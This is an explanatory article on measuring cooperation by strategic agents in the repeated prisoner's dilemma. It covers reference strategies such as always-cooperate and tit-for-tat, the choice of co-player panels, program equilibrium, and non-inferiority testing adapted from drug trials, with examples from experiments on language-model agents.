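# How to measure cooperation by strategic agents that others may exploit: reference points and metrics

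## What do cooperation and exploitation mean in a repeated game?

In game theory, to cooperate is to choose an action that benefits another player but lowers one's own payoff. To exploit a player who cooperates is to gain at their expense by withholding that benefit. A strategic agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, adjusts its actions to what others do. It may cooperate with one partner and refuse another, and it may refuse out of greed or as a sensible defence against a partner who would take advantage. Researchers can't distinguish these reasons by counting how often the agent cooperates. To judge how well it cooperates, they therefore have to decide what to record, which partners to test it with, and what result would have been good enough.

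### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect, without any binding agreement. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation devised the game and in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent.

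In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Game theorists call such an option strictly dominant. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

With these payoffs, a player who exploits a cooperator by defecting gets 2 points more than under mutual cooperation (5 instead of 3), while the cooperator gets 3 fewer (0 instead of 3). The pair's joint payoff drops from 6 to 5. Players who take turns exploiting each other therefore average 2.5 points per round, less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation.

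### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other has done. Defecting may therefore raise a player's payoff in one round but lower it in later ones. The size of that later loss depends on how likely further rounds are, so theorists add a continuation probability, δ (delta), which is the probability that another round follows the current one. The same mathematics covers an endless game in which players discount later payoffs by a factor of δ per round. At δ = 0.9, a match (the whole series of rounds between the same two players) lasts ten rounds on average.

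The harshest way to make defection costly is a strategy known as grim trigger, which cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use it to find out when cooperation can hold. A player who faces grim trigger and always cooperates earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns T, and from then on can get no more than P per round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

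δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a player earns 30 points by cooperating and 14 by defecting. At δ = 0.3, cooperating earns about 4.3 points and defecting about 5.4, so the threat is too weak to deter defection. Above the threshold, two players who both use grim trigger are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

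This changes when players know which round is last. In that round, neither player has future rounds to consider, so both defect. Nothing in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists call this backward induction. It depends on strong assumptions about what each player knows of the other's rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of known length behave much like people in open-ended ones until the final few rounds. Still, it is a good reason not to tell players when a match will end.

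A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, here 1 point per round. A player who always defects gets at least P in every round, and no strategy can guarantee more, because a co-player who always defects never leaves anyone more than P. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, instead use the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player. The two values are equal in the prisoner's dilemma, and Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, points out that they also equal each player's payoff in the equilibrium of the one-round game.

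The folk theorem, the best-known result about repeated games, uses the security value as a lower bound on payoffs. For any pair of average payoffs that the two players could produce between them and that gives each more than its security value, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those payoffs if both players care enough about the future. The proof that Fudenberg and Maskin give for the basic version generalises grim trigger. Both players follow a pattern of play that produces the chosen payoffs, and if either departs from it, the other holds that player to its security value for good.

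This includes mutual cooperation at 3 points each, but also many other outcomes. For example, one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every fourth round, with both threatening permanent defection if the pattern breaks. They would average 2.25 and 3.5 points per round. Both averages exceed the 1 point each would get from permanent defection, so patient players can sustain the arrangement even though one is exploiting the other. We therefore learn little about whether two agents cooperate well from knowing that they are in equilibrium.

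In experiments, people cooperate more often when an equilibrium can support cooperation, but many still don't. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects, who played a series of matches with changing partners. By the seventh match, 49 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation where an equilibrium could support it, against 14 per cent where none could. The rates varied widely with the details of the game, even where cooperation was possible. Doubt about the other player partly explains why some subjects did not try to cooperate. With the payoffs used here, someone who thinks the co-player is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect needs a δ of at least 0.6, not 0.5, before grim trigger is the better choice.

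### Four strategies over ten rounds

A strategy, in this literature, is a complete rule that fixes a player's move after every possible history. Besides grim trigger, three others recur constantly:

- Always-cooperate (ALLC) cooperates in every round whatever the co-player does.
- Always-defect (ALLD) defects in every round whatever the co-player does.
- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates first and then repeats the co-player's last move.

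TFT and grim trigger are both reciprocators, meaning they cooperate with those who cooperate and stop when the other side defects. In 15 of the 17 experimental conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies, ALLD, grim trigger and TFT together account for most of what people did. ALLC was rare, at 3 per cent or less in all but two conditions, though it reached 24 per cent in one.

The table gives the totals when these strategies play ten rounds without mistakes. The fixed length makes the sums easy to check and doesn't affect play, because none of the strategies depends on the round number.

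| Pairing (row player first) | Totals | Joint total |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC – ALLC | 30 / 30 | 60 |
| ALLC – TFT | 30 / 30 | 60 |
| TFT – TFT | 30 / 30 | 60 |
| ALLC – ALLD | 0 / 50 | 50 |
| TFT – ALLD | 9 / 14 | 23 |
| ALLD – ALLD | 10 / 10 | 20 |

Each entry is one round's payoff times ten, except for TFT against ALLD. In round 1, TFT has nothing to copy and cooperates while ALLD defects, so TFT gets 0 and ALLD gets 5. In rounds 2 to 10, TFT copies ALLD's previous defection and ALLD keeps defecting, so each gets 1 per round. TFT therefore ends with 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, and ALLD with 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. ALLD exploits TFT only in round 1, which is why TFT finishes one point below the 10 it could have secured by defecting throughout.

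Grim trigger would produce the same totals as TFT in every row. The two strategies differ only when a co-player defects and later cooperates again. Suppose a co-player defects in round 3 and cooperates in the other nine rounds. TFT defects once, in round 4, then returns to cooperating, and both players end on 29. Grim trigger defects from round 4 to the end even though the co-player is cooperating, and it finishes with 41 to the co-player's 11. At least by the definition above, this continued punishment has become exploitation, and it earns grim trigger 12 points more than TFT.

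### Measure, panel and reference point

Testing strategies against a common field of opponents goes back to Robert Axelrod. In the early 1980s, he invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. TFT, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, had the highest average score in both.

A result like that depends on separate decisions about what to measure, which players to test the agent against, and which reference point to use. These decisions are easy to confuse.

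The measure is the quantity that the evaluator records, such as how often the agent cooperates, its own payoff, or the joint payoff of both players. For TFT against ALLD, these are one cooperative move in ten, 9 points and 23 points. Different measures can rank the same agents differently. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving code and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Among the top fifteen entries, the one that cooperated most often (in 95 per cent of its moves) came twelfth on points, and the one that cooperated least often (80 per cent) came fifth.

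The first three rows of the table are identical, so nobody could tell ALLC, TFT and grim trigger apart on a panel (the set of co-players) made up only of cooperative partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe the same difficulty with human subjects, because when both sides cooperate throughout, the record fits several strategies equally well. A panel needs some defectors to show how an agent responds to defection.

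How strategies rank therefore depends heavily on how many defectors the panel contains and of what kind. Against a panel of one ALLC player and one ALLD player, the scores in the table add up to 60 for ALLD, 39 for TFT and 30 for ALLC. If a TFT player replaces the ALLC player, TFT still scores 39 and ALLC still scores 30, but ALLD falls to 24, from first place to last. No strategy is best against every panel. Constant defection earns the most when the other players ignore past moves, but constant cooperation earns more than constant defection when they all play grim trigger.

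TFT's reputation illustrates this. In reruns by Knight and colleagues, TFT won 63 per cent of the time against the original field, and it remained the most frequent winner when they added up to four newer strategies. When they added all 209 newer strategies in their library, it dropped out of the top sixteen. The original field was unusually friendly, because its entrants knew the results of the first tournament and many had designed programs to resemble TFT or to get along with programs like it. The 1980s result is sound, but it only shows how well TFT did against those opponents.

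The reference point, or baseline, is the strategy or payoff value with which the evaluator compares the agent's result. The 9 points that TFT earns against ALLD over ten rounds are 5 fewer than its co-player earned, 1 fewer than the security value would give, and 21 fewer than mutual cooperation would have brought, but 9 more than ALLC would have earned against the same opponent. The same conduct therefore looks poor or respectable depending on the baseline. The choice of baseline also matters for whole tournaments. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak) observes that TFT had the best average in Axelrod's first tournament without winning a single pairwise encounter, so an evaluator who asked only whether an agent outscored its co-player would have found no merit in TFT.

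The folk theorem allows too many outcomes for theory to determine the right reference, so the evaluator has to pick one and defend it. ALLC is the obvious candidate for a test of cooperation, since no agent cooperates more, but it scores 0 points against ALLD, which makes the standard for that opponent 0.

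## Why is an agent that always cooperates a poor yardstick?

Asking whether an agent does about as well as ALLC is reasonable if the co-player also cooperates. If the co-player is ALLD, the comparison fails in a different way on each of the usual measures. The table gives the results of ten rounds against ALLD.

| Agent | Cooperation rate | Own payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 100% | 0 | 50 |
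| TFT | 10% | 9 | 23 |
| ALLD | 0% | 10 | 20 |

The number of times the agent cooperates determines every value in the table. Each time it cooperates with ALLD, it earns 1 point less than if it had defected, and ALLD earns 4 more. An agent that cooperates c times in ten rounds therefore earns 10 − c points and ALLD earns 10 + 4c, for a joint payoff of 20 + 3c.

### Cooperation rate

ALLC cooperates in 100 per cent of rounds with every co-player, so an evaluator can't learn from its rate how much cooperation a particular co-player warrants. Suppose the evaluator accepts any rate within ten percentage points of ALLC's. To pass in a ten-round match against ALLD, an agent then has to accept exploitation by cooperating in at least nine rounds, which earns it at most 1 point and ALLD at least 46.

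Against ALLD, TFT cooperates in only the first of ten rounds, so it fails. A tolerance wide enough to pass it, 90 points, would also pass an agent that cooperates with ALLC in only one round out of ten. Averaging over the panel doesn't solve the problem. Against one ALLC player and one ALLD player, TFT cooperates in 11 of 20 rounds, or 55 per cent, while an agent that tosses a coin before every move cooperates in about half. The evaluator can tell the two apart only by recording responses to cooperation and to defection separately.

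### Own payoff

If the evaluator compares points instead, ALLC is too easy to match. When a co-player's moves don't depend on the agent's (because it follows a fixed sequence or chooses at random, for example), defecting earns the agent more in every round, just as it would in a single-round game. Cooperating earns T − R fewer points than defecting (here 2) whenever the co-player cooperates, and P − S fewer (here 1) whenever it defects.

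In every round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns less than defecting, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player's moves don't depend on the player's, any strategy that ever defects therefore earns more than ALLC, and ALLD earns the most. If such a co-player cooperates in k of ten rounds, ALLC earns 3k points and ALLD earns 10 + 4k. For k = 5, that is 15 points against 30.

Powers and Shoham state the other half of this result in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*: defecting is the unique best response to any stationary opponent, meaning one that does not react to past play. If agents are tested against a panel of such opponents and must earn at least as much as ALLC, every agent therefore passes. ALLD passes by the widest margin, but even a faulty program that outputs random moves passes, since it averages 5 points against ALLD where ALLC gets 0.

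### Joint payoff

When an agent cooperates with a defector instead of defecting, the pair's payoff for the round changes from 2P to T + S, or from 2 to 5 with the usual payoffs. Over ten rounds against ALLD, ALLC therefore has a higher joint payoff than TFT, 50 to 23, even though ALLD takes all 50 points. ALLC also has the higher joint payoff against ALLD in any other prisoner's dilemma where T + S exceeds 2P.

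The definition of the game doesn't require that cooperating with a defector raise the joint payoff. With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, it lowers the joint payoff from 2P = 6 to T + S = 5. Whether the measure rewards an agent for accepting exploitation therefore depends on the payoffs the evaluator chose.

Experiments with language models show the same pattern. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), pairs of agents divided hats, books and balls that the two players valued differently. A hard-coded cooperator left each item to whoever valued it more and split the rest evenly, while a hard-coded defector claimed everything. When these two played each other, the cooperator averaged 68.3 and the defector 141.7, for a joint payoff of 210. A model trained to reciprocate earned 82.0 against the defector and held it to 86.5, for a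 joint payoff of only 168.5. An evaluator who looked only at joint payoff would rank the cooperator above the reciprocating model, even though the defector earned about twice as much as the cooperator.

That verdict assumes that the defector's behaviour is fixed. Someone who cares only about total welfare might still accept it, because 210 is more than 168.5. But if players can choose their strategies, each player in a population of ALLC players has a reason to switch to defection, because in the prisoner's dilemma ALLD earns 50 points from ALLC, while mutual cooperation would bring it only 30. Once everyone has switched, the joint payoff falls to 20.

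### ALLC as a co-player

ALLC also causes trouble as a member of the panel. Replacing an ALLC player with a TFT player, on a panel that also contains ALLD, moves ALLD from first place to last, as the earlier totals showed. Each panel member's contribution to ALLD's lead over TFT explains why:

- An ALLC player adds 20 points, because ALLD takes 50 from it and TFT takes 30.
- An ALLD player adds 1 point, because TFT loses a point in the first round.
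- A TFT or grim trigger player subtracts 16 points, because ALLD gets 14 from it and TFT gets 30.

To keep ALLD from coming out ahead, a panel therefore needs at least five reciprocators for every four ALLC players, and slightly more if it contains ALLD players too. A panel with one player of each of the three types has too few reciprocators, even if it seems balanced. ALLD wins on it with 74, to TFT's 69 and ALLC's 60. Adding a grim trigger player puts TFT ahead with 99, to ALLC's 90 and ALLD's 88.

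A small change in the entrants could also have changed the winner of Axelrod's first tournament. Hilbe and colleagues note that tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won if anyone had entered it.

Hilbe and colleagues sort many well-known strategies into partners and rivals. A partner aims to share the payoff of mutual cooperation but punishes a co-player who won't cooperate. A rival tries never to earn less than its co-player. ALLC is neither, and they suggest calling it "submissive" because it can never earn more than its co-player. In each round, either both players earn the same or ALLC earns S while its co-player earns T.

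### Why ALLC and TFT look alike

Tit-for-tat (TFT) differs from always cooperating (ALLC) only in how it responds to defection. If each agent is tested against copies of itself and none make mistakes, neither strategy ever encounters a defection. Both therefore score the same, and TFT gets no credit for its ability to retaliate.

The same gap affects populations whose members copy successful strategies. As Hilbe and colleagues explain, ALLC does just as well as TFT in a population of TFT players, so its share can grow by chance, a process that biologists call neutral drift. Nothing in the scores changes until a defector arrives. If a share y of the population uses ALLC and the rest use TFT, a lone ALLD player earns on average

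50y + 14(1 − y) = 14 + 36y

points per ten-round match. Everyone else earns 30. The defector does better once y exceeds 16/36, or about 44 per cent, and its strategy then begins to spread. A population can thus lose its protection against defectors while every member continues to earn the full cooperative score.

Defectors do not dominate forever either. Among ALLD players, a suspicious version of TFT, which defects first and then copies its partner's last move, does as well as ALLD. It too can spread by drift, and more cooperative strategies can then take over. In the models that Hilbe and colleagues review, cooperation rises and falls in cycles.

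When players make mistakes, ALLC scores higher than TFT in self-play. Suppose one player defects by accident in round 3. Two ALLC players keep cooperating and finish with a joint payoff of 59. Two TFT players copy each other's last move, so they take turns defecting until the match ends and finish with 52. An evaluator who added mistakes to a self-play test, but no defectors to the panel, would conclude that ALLC was the better design.

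Piche and colleagues found that self-play scores were also misleading in a second game, in which players exchange messages and then divide coins. They trained one group of agents to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and these agents became unconditional cooperators. In self-play, the cooperators averaged 49.9 each, while agents trained to reciprocate averaged 41.6. But against agents that had learned to be greedy, the cooperators got 17.5 and the reciprocal agents got 26.2.

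### Grim trigger or ALLC?

Putting both ALLC and grim trigger on a panel creates another problem for agents that learn during a match. The best-response value is the highest payoff an agent can get against its particular co-player. Powers and Shoham found that no learning algorithm can guarantee coming close to this value when the co-player may be either grim trigger or ALLC.

In a long match, the best response to ALLC is to defect always, which averages 5 points per round. The best response to grim trigger is to cooperate always, which averages 3. Both co-players cooperate until the agent defects, so the agent can't tell them apart without defecting at least once. If the co-player turns out to be grim trigger, cooperation ends and the agent can average no more than 1 from then on. If the agent never defects, it averages 3 against ALLC instead of 5. Either way, there is a co-player against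 whom it averages 2 points per round less than the best response would. More computing power or a better learning rule would not help, because the agent can only identify the co-player by defecting, which ends cooperation with grim trigger.

A single early defection against tit-for-tat loses the agent only 1 of the 30 points it would otherwise earn over ten rounds, whereas defecting in round 1 against grim trigger leaves it with at most 14.

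Powers and Shoham propose two solutions. The evaluator can restrict the class of co-players, for instance to those that respond only to the agent's moves and not to their own. This allows TFT but excludes grim trigger, which keeps defecting because it has already defected. Alternatively, the evaluator can lower the target to the best average the agent can still attain after its opening moves. The lower target is awkward for a test of cooperation, because an agent that provokes grim trigger in round 1 and defects ever after meets it by earning 1 point per round, the best it can still get.

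Later researchers mostly restrict the class of opponents they consider. In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021) cite the same pair of strategies to explain why they prove guarantees only for specific kinds of opponent. One of their classes consists of players with limited memory who have some chance of choosing each action after any history, so no single move can permanently rule out cooperation.

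Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, point out that the impossibility depends on the agent having only one chance. If it meets several opponents of the same type, each match starts with no history, but the agent keeps what it has learned. Their example is an auctioneer who sells repeatedly to the same pool of bidders. Over ten matches against grim trigger players, an agent could sacrifice the first, scoring 14 points, and earn 30 in each of the other nine. Its total would be 284, which is 16 points below perfect play, or 1.6 per match. An evaluator using the best-response value as a reference with both strategies on the panel should therefore allow repeated matches and tell the agent when it is facing the same type again.

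### Should an agent exploit an unconditional cooperator?

Defecting against ALLC is the best response if only payoffs matter. But researchers disagree about whether an agent ought to do so, most sharply in work on programs that read each other's code.

In this setting, each player submits a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes this setting as a fairly literal model of how AI systems could interact if the people deploying them published the code. ALLC and ALLD are known in the literature as CooperateBot and DefectBot.

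*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) studies FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. The system can prove that the two FairBots would cooperate if their cooperation were provable, so it can prove that they cooperate.

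FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which earns it 3 points when defecting would earn it 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot, and exploits CooperateBot, which doesn't.

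PrudentBot's second condition is necessary. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within the class of programs they study, one that checks only how the opponent treats it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. It must also check how the opponent treats another program. A player in a repeated game faces a similar obstacle, because a reciprocator and an unconditional cooperator treat a cooperative partner identically. PrudentBot can tell them apart by reading their code, but the player has to defect to find out and bear the consequences.

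Barasz and colleagues argue that people who praise FairBot for cooperating with an agent that trusts it blindly are treating CooperateBot too much like a person. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would conclude that they owe it to the virus to go out and infect their friends. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post about the paper, adds that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks for not falling on it. Barasz and colleagues also quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who argued in the 1980s that rational play includes being able to exploit an opponent's bad play.

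These arguments are convincing for viruses and rocks. But if you care about the other party's welfare, the payoffs change and the situation may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. LaVictoire raises this caveat about beings whose interests matter to you but who can't predict what you will do. Barasz and colleagues say that such considerations apply far more to humans than to viruses.

The disagreement therefore depends on what the payoffs represent. If they include everything the agent values, exploiting CooperateBot follows from the definition of the game. In most tests of cooperation, however, the payoffs are points or money, and the evaluator may also care about the co-player. An agent that defects against ALLC for ten rounds gets 20 more points than it would by cooperating, and its partner gets 30 fewer. If the partner represents a trusting customer or a less capable program acting for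 someone, an evaluator can reasonably count that as a fault, even if the argument about viruses implies otherwise.

Equilibrium analysis doesn't settle how an agent should treat an unconditional cooperator. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes defecting against unconditional cooperators as PrudentBot's main goal. It reports that two PrudentBots form a Nash equilibrium with mutual cooperation, and so do two FairBots. Neither equilibrium includes CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so how a player would treat it makes no difference there.

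An agent may have a self-interested reason not to exploit a cooperator if it expects third parties to punish exploitation. Barasz and colleagues show that if two programs in their class ever behave differently towards another member of it, some third program in the class cooperates with one and defects against the other. Some program would therefore reward FairBot and punish PrudentBot. The researchers doubt that programs as contrived as some of their examples would arise naturally. But among people or firms with reputations, it is easy to imagine someone refusing to deal with a partner known to take advantage of the trusting.

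### Where ALLC is useful

ALLC is an informative reference when the co-player reciprocates, because the co-player's moves then depend on the agent's and the dominance argument no longer applies. Over ten rounds against TFT, ALLC earns 30 points and ALLD earns 14. An agent that defects only in the first round earns 29, so even one unprovoked defection lowers the score. ALLC also has the highest cooperation rate and the highest possible joint payoff, 60, so the different measures agree. These results assume a match with no announced end, since an agent that knew which round was last could earn 32 by defecting in it.

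ALLC also provides a ceiling for cooperation among cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ceiling is easy to calculate, at 6 points per round for the two players combined. In richer games, researchers can estimate it from the scores of trained cooperators. Piche and colleagues measured 49.9 for such agents in the coin game, which was almost the maximum. The reciprocal agents scored 41.6 when they met each other, about 83 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought.

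Playing against ALLC can test whether an agent holds back when it could exploit someone safely. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, reciprocal agents cooperated with ALLC in the prisoner's dilemma. But they outscored it by 134 to 102.7 in the item-division game and by 44.9 to 37.1 in the coin game. The researchers call this partial exploitation, and matches against defectors could not have revealed it. Its size is uncertain because ALLC's scores in the two games had standard deviations of 19.4 and 9.6, respectively, across eight training runs.

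To test restraint, the evaluator should record the co-player's payoff separately from the agent's total. As the co-player, ALLC earns 30 points against TFT and 0 against ALLD, so ALLD ranks last for restraint even though it ranks first on points in the same matches.

The evaluator also has to consider what the agent knows. Suppose a purely self-interested agent must choose between always cooperating and always defecting, and thinks its partner is either ALLC or grim trigger. It will cooperate out of caution unless it puts the chance of ALLC above 44 per cent, a threshold calculated in the same way as the one for the spread of defectors among TFT players. When it cooperates, it behaves exactly like an agent with scruples about exploiting others. To tell them apart, the evaluator can inform the agent that its partner will cooperate whatever happens, or let it learn this over several matches.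 A self-interested agent will then start to defect.

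## What does it take to show that an agent is no worse than a reference?

ALLC is a reasonable reference when the co-player reciprocates, but the evaluator still has to decide how close an agent's score must come to ALLC's. The two scores will differ a little in any test with some randomness, and a small shortfall may not matter. Medical researchers use non-inferiority testing to show that a new drug works about as well as an existing one, and most of the method carries over to repeated games.

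### Why finding no difference proves nothing

The lack of a statistically significant difference between the two averages does not show that the agent is as good as the reference. A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, and the evaluator rejects that assumption only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. This seldom happens with little data, so an evaluator who ran only a few matches could find no significant difference between almost any agent and the reference.

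In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) used data from 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors to test whether each person chose moves uniformly at random. For 305 of them (61 per cent), the test failed to reject the null hypothesis that they did, and he concluded that they were following the random strategy. Fifty rounds are too few to support that conclusion. Someone who picks rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each would pass a frequency check of this kind about nine times in ten.

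### Reversing the burden of proof

In a non-inferiority test, researchers start by assuming that the new drug is worse, and the data have to refute that. The main American reference is the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for companies seeking approval. Before the trial, the researchers fix a margin M, the largest shortfall that would still be acceptable. For an agent in a repeated game, let D be its average payoff minus the reference's. The hypotheses are then:

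- Null hypothesis: D ≤ −M, so the agent falls short by the margin or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: D > −M, so any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

The evaluator calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for D and declares the agent non-inferior only if the whole interval lies above −M. In practice, this means checking the lower bound:

measured difference − 1.96 × standard error > −M.

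An agent whose true shortfall equals the margin then has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing by luck.

Suppose an agent averages 0.08 points per round less than the reference, with a standard error of 0.05. The lower bound is −0.08 − 1.96 × 0.05 = −0.178, so the agent passes if the margin is 0.2 but fails if it is 0.1. Failing means only that the evaluator can't rule out that the agent is 0.1 points worse. If the measured difference stayed the same, the agent would need about 24 times as many matches to pass with the 0.1 margin.

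The table compares this result with two others, also invented.

| Difference per round | Standard error | 95% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Passes M = 0.2? | Passes M = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0.05 | −0.178 to 0.018 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.294 to 0.294 | No | No | No |
| −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.119 to −0.041 | Yes | Yes | No |

An agent with a measured difference of zero can fail because the evaluator has too little data, a case the FDA also illustrates for drugs. An agent can also pass despite being significantly worse than the reference, as in the last row. The accurate description of a passing agent is therefore "not worse by 0.2 points or more" rather than "no worse".

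The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results. Someone who already knows that the lower bound is −0.178 can choose a margin of 0.2 to get a pass, or 0.15 to get a failure. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) strongly discourages setting or changing the margin afterwards, because it is hard to show convincingly that the data didn't influence the choice. It also says that researchers who tried and failed to show that a drug is better can rarely switch to claiming that it is no worse.

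### How large can the margin be?

A drug that is worse than the existing treatment by that treatment's entire benefit has no benefit. The FDA therefore caps the margin at the existing treatment's advantage over a placebo, which it calls M1. Researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept.

The FDA used this method to evaluate reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1 points. To be cautious, the FDA used the lower bound as M1, and it required a new drug to preserve at least half of that effect. The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points compared with streptokinase. The trial met this requirement, and the FDA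 approved the drug.

The size of the margin also determines what a pass means. If researchers rule out only that a new drug loses all of the existing drug's benefit, they have shown that it is better than a placebo, which the EMA calls absolute efficacy. To show that it works nearly as well as the existing drug (relative efficacy), they need a margin they can justify by what the loss would mean for patients. In a test of cooperation, the equivalent of the placebo is a floor, a strategy that shows none of the conduct the evaluator is looking for. An agent that beats the floor can still be far below the reference.

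### Could the test have detected a bad agent?

Two drugs will produce similar results if both work or if neither does. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline, therefore requires evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. For conditions such as depression and angina, well-run trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from a placebo, so a finding of non-inferiority there means little.

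A self-play test has the same defect, because ALLC, TFT and grim trigger all score 30 in it. An agent can pass a non-inferiority test on a panel of this kind at any margin and still have no defense against a defector.

Most non-inferiority trials have no placebo group, because withholding an effective treatment from seriously ill patients would be unethical. Researchers have to estimate the existing drug's advantage over placebo from earlier trials and assume that it still holds. This is called the constancy assumption, and it can fail without anyone noticing. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the standard drugs of the time. Patients now take other drugs as well, and the old trials can't show how much ACE inhibitors help patients who also take those.

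In a repeated game, the advantage of cooperating depends on the number of rounds and on the co-players. Over n rounds against TFT, ALLC earns 3n points and ALLD earns n + 4, so ALLC's advantage is 2n − 4, which is 16 points for ten rounds but only 2 for three. An evaluator who set a margin of 2 points per match for ten rounds and kept it for three would accept losing almost the entire advantage. If a quarter of the supposed TFT players in fact cooperate unconditionally, ALLC's average advantage over ten rounds falls from 16 points to 7, because ALLD earns 50 points from each of them.

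The constancy assumption is especially doubtful when the players are language models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play the ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. They told each model to be strategic and maximise its payoff, but varied whether the instruction appeared as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

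Against ALLC, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Defecting against ALLC earns exactly 2 points more than cooperating, so the table must have switched the model from almost always cooperating to almost always defecting. Changing how the history of play was presented had a much smaller effect, mostly under 0.2 points per round. But 0.2 was the whole margin in the invented example, so even a change this small could decide whether an agent passes.

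The most direct solution is to test the floor alongside the agent and the reference. Drug researchers call this a three-arm trial, and the EMA considers it scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. That objection doesn't apply when the players are programs, since ALLD's extra matches harm nobody. If ALLD doesn't score well below the reference against the reciprocators on the panel, the test couldn't have detected a bad agent, and the evaluator should discard the result. With human co-players, the extra matches use up money and goodwill, so the evaluator may have to keep this part short.

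Careless work is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority test. Most mistakes in a drug trial hide the difference between treatments, which makes it harder to prove that a drug is better but, as the FDA warns, can make it easier to prove that it is no worse. Suppose an agent is really 0.25 points per round worse than the reference, but in 30 per cent of matches a software fault replaces both players' moves with a default. The agent and the reference then score the same in those matches, so the average difference shrinks to 0.175, and with enough matches the agent passes a margin of 0.2. The evaluator should therefore report such faults and decide in advance how to handle crashed or unfinished matches, because leaving them out could help an agent that tends to crash when its partner defects.

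### Using ALLD as the floor

Regulators wrote these rules for medicines, and applying them to the prisoner's dilemma is reasoning by analogy. The arithmetic is exact, but there is no official list of floors and margins for games.

ALLD is the obvious floor for a test of cooperation because it never cooperates. The table shows how many more points each cooperative reference earns than ALLD over ten rounds.

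| Co-player | ALLD's score | ALLC's advantage over ALLD | TFT's advantage over ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 10 | −10 | −1 |
| TFT | 14 | +16 | +16 |

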